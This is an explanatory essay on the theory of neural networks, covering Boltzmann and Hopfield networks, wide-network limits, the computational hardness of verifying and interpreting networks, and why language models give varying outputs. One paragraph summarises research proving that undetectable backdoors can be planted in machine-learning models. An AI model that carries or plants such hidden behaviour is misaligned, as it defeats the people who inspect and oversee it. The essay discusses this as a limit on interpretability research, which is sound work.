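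If the weights are symmetric and we run the noisy network for long enough, it visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), so low-energy states are the most common. Training adjusts the weights until the states the network visits on its own resemble the examples. The visible units hold the data, and the hidden units can come to represent regularities in it.

Training compares two situations. In the first, we fix the visible units to an example from the data, let the hidden units run, and measure the average of S_i·S_j for every connected pair. In the second, we let all the units run freely and measure the same averages. Each weight then changes by

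Δw_ij = ε × (average of S_i·S_j with data − average of S_i·S_j running freely)

where ε is a small constant. If two units agree more often with the data than they do on their own, the weight between them goes up. *Boltzmann Machines*, a text from Hinton's course site, notes that this rule doesn't need to send error signals backwards through the network, as the usual training method for deep networks does.

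A trained machine can also complete partial data. We fix some visible units to an input and let the rest run, and the state they reach is one random draw from the states that fit the input. Suppose a unit fixed at +1 represents an ambiguous drawing that could show a duck or a rabbit. It has a weight of 0.5 to both a "duck" unit and a "rabbit" unit, and the weight between those two is −1. At T = 0.5, the states "duck only" and "rabbit only" each occur 47% of the time. Both units are on in about 6% of cases, and they are almost never both off.

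The same input can therefore produce different answers, but the weights determine how often each occurs. If we raise the weight connecting the drawing to "duck" from 0.5 to 0.75, 66% of the answers are "duck" alone and 24% are "rabbit" alone.

A network can settle into one of several memories at random even if its units aren't noisy. In Hopfield's original model, each unit followed its inputs exactly, but the units updated in random order. Hopfield found that an ambiguous starting state led to "a statistical choice between the memory states it most resembles".

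### Why this theory works and why it doesn't carry over directly

A trained Boltzmann machine can have the same units and energy formula as a Hopfield network, but its weights are different, so m = tanh(m/T) doesn't generally describe it.

In Hopfield's network, we know the formula for every weight, and the stored patterns are random and independent. The cross-talk is then a sum of many independent contributions, so we can calculate its size without looking at any particular weight. Every unit is also connected to every other, so their individual fluctuations average out. According to Mehlig, this is why such a simple approximation works so well here, although it is often only a rough guide elsewhere in physics.

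Photographs of faces resemble one another, and so do English sentences, so real data are unlike random patterns. Hopfield tried storing an eighth pattern that resembled one of seven random patterns in a network of 100 units. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, the network usually kept them distinct but with slight errors, and when they differed in 10, they often merged. How well a network stores patterns thus depends on how they relate to one another as well as on how many there are, and the capacity of 0.138 assumes that they are random. Even theories that allow any choice of weights have made this assumption. *Neural networks* (2023), which recounts the history of these calculations, says that Gardner and Derrida's result on the highest possible capacity was also for random and independent patterns.

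A second difficulty seems to me deeper in its consequences than the first, 

because it concerns the order parameter itself. We can calculate the overlap in a Hopfield network only because we know which patterns to compare its state with. Nobody has a list of the patterns that training has put into a language model, so a theorist would first have to discover the right summary variables. They may also be far more numerous than in a Hopfield network, where one number is enough for each stored pattern.

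### Theories of very wide networks

Theorists have had more success with trained networks by assuming that each layer has infinitely many neurons. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and compares it to deriving the laws of gases from an infinite number of molecules. The laws of an infinite network can be approximately correct for a large finite one.

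The result depends on how we scale the network's output. Suppose a layer has n neurons and the output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n. To change the output by 1, each neuron's contribution has to change by only 1/√n. This is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, and it approaches zero as n grows. Training can therefore change what the whole network does while hardly changing any neuron, which theorists call the lazy regime.

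Because the weights barely move, the output is very nearly a linear function of them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (gradient of f at θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their random starting values, and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. Training then becomes a version of linear regression. Its result depends on the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how much training on one would change the output for the other. Theorists can calculate the kernel from the network's architecture and use it to predict the average error on new data. The theory also explains why these networks tend to learn smooth, simple functions.

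But the lazy regime leaves out much of what makes deep networks useful. The hidden neurons respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, so the network never learns new features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that extra depth alone doesn't seem to help fully connected networks generalise in this regime. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. The theory may still be useful for fine-tuning, where an existing language model is trained further, because recent evidence suggests this process is close to linear.

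If we divide the output by n instead of √n, each neuron's contribution has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the layer is. This is the rich regime, in which neurons learn features. Theorists can still simplify the problem by describing how the neurons are distributed instead of following each one.

Simon and colleagues train a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiply its output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and cluster around the directions that the three neurons use. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls. The scaling factor thus determines whether individual neurons come to reflect the structure of the task.

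Under simplifying assumptions, theorists can also solve the equations of training exactly for networks without any nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but its training is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another. In these solutions, the network learns the strongest relationships in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

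Theorists have many separate results for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but no unified theory. Most of these results assume particular kinds of data, such as random inputs with a simple hidden rule. Simon and colleagues also say that many theorists assume, without proof, that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

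Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory of deep learning will come, but they expect it to describe the training process and coarse averages. They look to research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to explain the rest. The theory they expect might predict a language model's average error on new text very accurately without explaining why the model refuses one request and answers another.

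## Proofs about what can be derived from the parts

In a Hopfield network, theorists can derive a law for the whole network from the rules for its units. For some other systems, mathematicians have proved that no method can do this, or that no fast method can. Each of these theorems is about a whole family of systems, and finding a method that works for every member of a family is much harder than finding one that works only for the networks people actually train. The theorems therefore do not rule out explaining a large neural network, though people sometimes cite them as reasons to doubt that anyone ever will.

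### Undecidable properties of infinite magnets

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. Then someone could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what H outputs. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist.

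In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) extended this result to a model of magnets to strengthen Anderson's argument about emergence. The model, an Ising lattice, is a grid of spins, each 0 or 1, in which only neighbours interact. Its energy is a sum over pairs of spins, much like the energy of a Hopfield network. The lattices in the paper are infinite and repeat a finite block, so a short list of numbers describes all the interactions. A magnetic field sets the spins along one edge. Gu and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can take the description of any such lattice and compute its magnetization, the share of spins that are 1, in the state of lowest energy.

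The proof builds a computer out of spins:

1. For any logical operation, there is a block of spins that has its lowest energy only when the bottom row holds the correct output for the top row.
2. These blocks fit together so that each layer computes one time step of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule, like the Game of Life. The lowest-energy state then contains the automaton's entire history.
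3. Some automata can carry out any computation, and the share of cells that are alive over their whole history can depend on the result. No algorithm can work out that share in general.
4. "Magnifier blocks" are large groups of spins that are all 1 if a cell is alive and all 0 if it is dead. They make the magnetization depend almost entirely on the share of live cells, so an algorithm for one would give the other.

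The theorem allows many particular lattices to have simple solutions, and it applies only to infinite lattices. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists consider finite systems computable, but argue that physicists can't understand real materials without concepts, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite systems.

This is a reasonable reply for physics, but it doesn't help much with neural networks. A network that accepts inputs of limited length and precision has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could run them all. Undecidability returns only if we remove such limits. For example, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies a type of language model that carries a running state through the text. It proves that, in full generality, no algorithm can decide whether such a model has an input that produces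 a given behaviour.

### Irreducible systems with predictable summaries

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps cannot be done with much less work than running it for a million steps. Irreducibility is close to Bedau's weak emergence. Wolfram conjectured that most complicated-looking cellular automata are irreducible, as are many natural systems, which would explain why physicists find these natural systems so hard to predict.

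In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that physicists rarely need every detail. They studied the 256 simplest automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks and gave each block a single summary value. For 240 of the 256 automata, they found a new rule that predicts the summaries exactly from every starting row.

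Rule 146 is a good example, because its behaviour looks random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Suppose we summarise each block of three cells as 1 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So after three steps, a block is all 1s only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start. The summaries therefore follow a very simple rule (rule 128), under which every run of 1s loses a block from each end at each step.

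The summary leaves out most of what happens, though. In a random starting row, one block in eight has the summary value 1, and after one step of the new rule only one in 512 does. The summary soon becomes a row of zeros, while the cells underneath may still be changing in complicated ways. Rule 110, the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, has an even less useful summary. It records where the sequence 01010 occurs, and rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the summary is zero everywhere after the first step.

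Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether they failed to coarse-grain the 16 remaining rules for a deep reason or because their computers were too slow. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every automaton has a predictable summary at a large enough scale. They have shown that an irreducible system can still be predictable at some level, though a summary at that level is useful only if it includes what we want to know.

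### Checking one property of a ReLU network

For finite systems, the obstacle is the time the computation takes. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete properties of finite ones. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check any proposed solution fast, and if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem whose solutions can be checked fast. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for solving NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

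*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a ReLU network and some linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, decide whether any input satisfies them all. For example, we might want to know whether the network gives the wrong advice for any positions of two aircraft within a certain range.

Checking a proposed input is easy, because we can just run the network. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron handles this clause:

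y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The network adds up the y values of all the clauses, and the constraint requires the total to equal the number of clauses. (A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for checking networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

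The difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns. Standard methods can check any one pattern quickly, but n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

However, a large upper limit doesn't prove that a problem is hard. For example, a single layer of 300 ReLU neurons with one input has at most 301 patterns, because each neuron switches at only one point as the input increases. The NP-completeness proof shows that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time for every network.

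Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of 45 real networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program waits as long as possible before guessing whether a neuron is on or off, and often never has to. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

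Language models are still too large for this. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that verifiers can't yet handle all of even GPT-2, a model from 2019. Ladner and Althoff therefore work on one layer at a time. They study simpler networks that researchers train to imitate part of a model using features, which are patterns of activation that people can label. They prove a limit on how much such an imitation can differ from the original for a range of activations covering paraphrases of a sentence.

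Retraining one of these imitations to make it easier to verify lowered the proven limit by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features for the original sentence could be guaranteed to stay among the strongest for every paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

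### Finding the neurons responsible

Many researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, a small set of connected neurons that produces it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how hard it is to find circuits in networks made only of MLP layers. One problem they study is deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input when everything else is removed. They prove that this problem is NP-complete.

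If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that it agrees with the network on every input. Looking for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help in general, because no fast method can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow.

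Hardness proofs of this kind use networks designed to contain a difficult puzzle. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), which proves similar results for explanations based on inputs, relies on the fact that a computer can quickly turn any circuit of logic gates into an equivalent neural network. Problems that are hard to solve for logic circuits are therefore also hard for neural networks as a class.

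An easier task is to find a circuit that works, together with one neuron whose removal breaks it. We list the neurons in any order and remove them from the front of the list. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron breaks it. We can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range. But the circuit may contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

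*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example that shows why finding the smallest circuit is harder. A network uses XOR to combine six parts, which compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. Everything except x2 cancels, so the part that computes x2 is enough by itself. But if we remove one part at a time and keep only the removals that leave the output unchanged, we can remove only the 0. The other four unnecessary parts cancel in pairs, so removing any one of them changes the output, and we are left with five parts.

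Adolfi and colleagues think such results help explain why circuits often match a network on test examples but fail elsewhere. Fast methods are good at finding circuits that work on known inputs, but they can't be expected to find the smallest circuit or guarantee agreement on all inputs. Hadad and colleagues made some progress on guarantees for standard image-recognition networks, using a verifier to find circuits that provably stay close to the full network throughout a region around each example.

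### From the worst case to trained networks

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about networks with two hidden neurons, each of which outputs only 0 or 1. The theorem shows that deciding whether any weights make such a network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. This does not make training impossible in practice, because the theorem is about the worst case, and engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

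The comparison is a little too optimistic, though. Someone who wants to explain a network has to deal with its existing weights, whereas an engineer can accept any weights that work well and can make the network larger if training fails.

A better reason for optimism is that networks learn from a structured world. Trees and cars have large-scale regularities that persist when small details change, whereas cryptographers designed the function SHA-256 to scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could find a useful shortcut. A network can predict text or images better by representing these large-scale regularities, so an explanation may be able to use them too. Even the Game of Life often contains so much repetition that an algorithm called Hashlife can run it far faster than a step-by-step simulation.

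A simple task doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, as ARC's mostly unexplained 432-parameter network shows. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far suggests they don't. They still conclude that their results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks, since easier versions of the questions can be useful.

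Networks can also be deliberately made hard to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient examiner could detect, even with all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger, statistical form of this result. These proofs rule out an efficient method for detecting hidden behaviour in every network, but they involve deliberate tampering and don't show that ordinary training hides anything in this way.

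ARC hopes to avoid the worst case by using the training process. Training has limited computing power, so it can't search all possible weights for the ones that are hardest to explain. ARC conjectures that a second program could follow the training and build an explanation as the network develops, using a similar amount of computing power.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a more exact conjecture about whether explanations exist. It concerns reversible circuits, which have 3n input bits and 3n output bits and are made of logic gates that can also run backwards. Such a circuit would be surprising if no input ending in n zeros gave an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the chance that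 none did would be about 10^−445.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short string as input. For every circuit that has the property, some string makes the program accept, and for 99% of random circuits no string does. The string acts as an explanation of the coincidence. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes certain wide random neural networks as another test case, because their outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

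ARC writes that a disproof might make it give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in its sense. A proof would be encouraging, but it would only guarantee that short explanations of these circuits exist. Those explanations could still be very hard to find, or impossible for people to understand.

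## Repeated runs: why the same input gives different outputs

Chatbots often give different outputs for the same input, unlike the circuits in ARC's conjecture, which always give the same one. Most of the variation comes from sampling each token at random, and much of the rest comes from rounding errors, which engineers now know how to control. Neither source involves noisy units like those in a Boltzmann machine.

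### How the program picks a token

The softmax function turns the network's logits into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87, so the probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. Halving the temperature doubles every logit before the exponential, which raises the leading token's probability and lowers the other two.

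| Temperature | Logit 2.0 | Logit 1.5 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. The softmax formula for token probabilities also gives the probabilities of a Boltzmann machine's states, with negative energies in place of logits.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the random choice as a lookup. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. At T = 1, the first token gets the stretch from 0 to 0.57, the second gets 0.57 to 0.92, and the third gets the rest. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.60 selects the second token.

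The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from the seed. Random sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, because the same seed and the same probabilities produce the same draws and the same text.

Many programs also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling starts from the most likely token and keeps adding the next most likely until their probabilities total at least p. In the example at T = 1, setting k to 2 or p to 0.9 removes the third token, and the other two rise to 62% and 38%. Setting p to 0.5 leaves only the first token, which is then always chosen.

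Small chances of a different token add up quickly over a long text. Suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%. Two runs then pick the same token 82% of the time, and the chance that they match for 100 tokens in a row is about one in 400 million.

A standard transformer carries out the same operations in the same order each time, and the random draw happens only after it has computed the logits. Hydari and Iqbal warn against imagining that the network itself explores random lines of reasoning. The results of the draw may not look random either. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 model picked only 42 when asked for random numbers from 1 to 100 without reasoning first. Presumably the network gave 42 nearly all of the probability, so the sampler almost always chose it.

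### Why greedy decoding doesn't always repeat

With greedy decoding, the program always takes the token with the highest logit. It makes no random draws, so the seed is irrelevant and the same prompt should always give the same text. (Users can't always choose this setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value they send.)

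Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, gave two small models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, the result was 0.99 for both models, so almost every run produced a new text. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), it was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which Nicholson ran locally. A perfectly repeatable model would have produced one text per prompt and scored between 0.03 and 0.05, so greedy decoding removed most of the variation but not all of it. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so these figures don't measure how often the meaning changed.

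The remaining variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1004 after each addition and rounds it to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Language models often use a number format called BF16, which is about this coarse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the answer is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, a format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same answer.

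The usual explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next is parallel hardware. Language models mostly run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. If each part of a chip adds its result to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which part finishes first. Yuan and colleagues explain the variation this way.

Horace He argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) that this account is mostly wrong for language models. Some GPU routines do work that way, but running a language model normally uses none of them. When a test program multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results are identical to the last bit, even though the chip does many calculations in parallel.

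The batch does change, because a server processes many users' requests together and requests join and leave all the time. The GPU routines use the fastest method for the current batch size, and different methods add numbers in different orders. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and must add four numbers for each request. With one request, the processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. For the numbers above, a request would get 1010 when processed alone and 1000 in a batch of four.

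Only the size and shape of the batch affect a user's answer, not the words in other users' requests. Someone who knew every request on the server could predict each answer exactly, but an individual user can't see the other requests, so the answers seem to vary for no reason. This can also happen on servers that don't use GPUs.

The batch doesn't explain every case, though. Nicholson ran llama3.1-8b one request at a time and still found some variation, but didn't establish its cause. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model whose results matched exactly at only 30% of positions when the researchers reran it. They traced the problem to one attention routine in a widely used software library, and every position matched once they turned that routine off.

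### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Rounding errors affect greedy decoding only when they change which token is most probable, so the top two tokens must have similar probabilities. Yuan and colleagues give an example. On one hardware set-up, the model gave *know* a probability of 49.75% and *have* 43.91%. On another, it gave *have* 46.65% and *know* 46.64%. The two outputs differed from that token on, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

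He tested how often this happens with a large model, Qwen3-235B. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The outputs must have split further after that, since the most common text appeared only 78 times.

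He then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the model and prompt were the same and the GPU still worked in parallel. At least the first difference between the earlier texts is less worrying, because Queens is part of New York City and both answers were correct.

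Batch-invariant routines are slower, because no single order of addition is fastest for every batch size. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the normal software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Zhao and colleagues found that such routines can reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed down by 56%.

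Engineers have since found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then fill the batch with dummy requests so that its size never changes. This produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant routines, but it wastes computation when a server has few users. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens the fast way, checks them later with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any that don't match. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this method discarded 18% to 45% of tokens, depending on the model.

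*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the AI company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant routines that lose very little speed. *Detent* (2026) reports nearly normal speed from a method that stops the batch from affecting which routine the software selects. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that image generators have the same problem, and found no fix that anyone had tested on them.

### How much the rounding errors matter

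Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much rounding changes token probabilities. They ran ten questions from a general knowledge test 50 times each, in batches with other questions, using four open models and four types of chip. The highest and lowest values over the 50 runs were almost the same for about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, and around five percentage points apart for about 1%.

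The logits moved by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax makes this matter much more for some tokens than for others. If there are only two tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability by about

p × (1 − p) × d

If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1 points. Rounding therefore affects intermediate probabilities most. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in every model and on every chip they tested, including versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding, since it shows how many of the answer's tokens had intermediate probabilities.

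Yuan and colleagues measured the test scores of four models, using greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and about 9,200 tokens for the length of its answers. For an ordinary model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. A small difference can grow over more tokens in a long answer, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens were often nearly tied in the reasoning models.

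The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because the contest has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. But the text of more than 90% of the answers to those 500 problems differed somewhere between set-ups.

With FP32 arithmetic, only 2.2% of the answers differed, and the variation in the AIME score disappeared. However, FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

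Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Both results could be right, because the studies varied different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch on a single GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed the number of GPUs.

Rounding matters less when researchers sample at random and average over many runs. Yuan and colleagues also ran the AIME problems 64 times each at a temperature of 0.7. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across set-ups of only 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Scores varied no more in BF16, the coarser format, so most of the remaining variation was probably sampling noise.

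### How one token changes what an agent does

Most swaps of one likely token for another probably change only the wording. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that changing one of a few key tokens changes how the rest of the text turns out. For example, a story in which Billy wakes up in a hotel will go differently from one in which he wakes up in a spaceship.

Such tokens are especially important in agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as searching files or issuing refunds. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent responding to a complaint about a refund. In a simplified version, the model chooses between four actions with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, it looks up the order 64% of the time, passes the case to a human 20% of the time, asks a question 14% of the time and refuses the request 2% of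 the time.

Suppose the draw selects the second option. The agent never looks up the order, so the order's details never enter the model's input, and every later decision starts from different information. The text the model writes determines the agent's action, and what the agent finds out from that action becomes part of the next input. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would look up the order 87% of the time. But if a task involved five decisions with odds like these, the agent would take the most likely option in all five in only about half of its runs.

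For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in overall score. Temperature zero didn't reduce this spread and only delayed the first difference between runs. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56.

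In one case at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. The next words were a plan to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The runs diverged before the agent had used any tool, so a change in its environment can't have caused the difference.

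DeepSWE-preview solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, so chance decided the outcome mainly for those in between. It solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. If it had a 34.4% chance on every problem, it would solve about 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and 0.5% of them all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

An agent's runs can also differ because a website changed, a database gained new entries, or a company updated the model without changing its name. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed prevents none of these changes. To repeat an agent's run exactly, an engineer also has to record what every tool returned and replay it.

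### Whether variability is worth keeping

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that engineers should not try to make language models always give the same answer. In their view, a model's abilities lie in its whole range of possible answers, and a single answer hides most of them. For example, a model can often solve more mathematics problems if it samples several solutions and the most common answer is chosen. Repeated sampling is also important for safety, because testers who only use greedy decoding may never see a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 100 runs.

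Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that outputs may differ between runs but keep the same frequencies, and semantic stability means that the wording may vary but the meaning doesn't. They think the last two matter more for most purposes, although they accept that exact repetition is valuable for finding bugs and for some kinds of training.

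Their experiments support this less well than their arguments do. In one, they gave 17 models reworded versions of standard language-understanding questions and measured how much of their original accuracy the models kept. Claude kept 85% to 91% with random sampling and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But the random condition took a majority vote over ten answers and the greedy condition used only one, so the gain may come mostly from voting.

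The case against determinism also confuses batch-invariant arithmetic with greedy decoding. Batch-invariant arithmetic removes accidental variation but still allows useful variation from sampling. An engineer can sample at a temperature of 1 with ten different seeds, get ten different answers, and later reproduce any of them exactly. Zhao and colleagues tested their method with sampling, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a fixed seed. For all 32 prompts and all three models, the tokens were the same whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32.

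Repeatable runs make rare failures much easier to investigate, because a programmer can make them happen again. They also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces the good ones. Usually one program generates the answers and another does the training. Their rounding errors differ, so the second program is in effect training a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this made the model's performance collapse partway through training. When the team made the two programs match exactly, training went smoothly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

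### Claims about frequencies

If a model can respond to the same prompt in several ways, a claim about its behaviour needs to include how often that behaviour occurs. "The model refuses this request" should be something like "the model refused in 100 of 100 runs at a temperature of 1". Even that result doesn't rule out exceptions, because a model that complied 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 100 times in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs.

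A claim about a model's performance should also state the settings used. With one kind of agent software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the software problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both of the temperatures Bjarnason and colleagues tried. Many published comparisons rely on a single run, but Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 to detect an improvement of one point.

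Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one chain of thought is not enough to show which step led to a model's decision. They keep the text up to a chosen point, let the model write the rest many times, and count how often it reaches each decision. If the model usually reaches the same decision with or without a certain sentence, that sentence probably didn't cause it.

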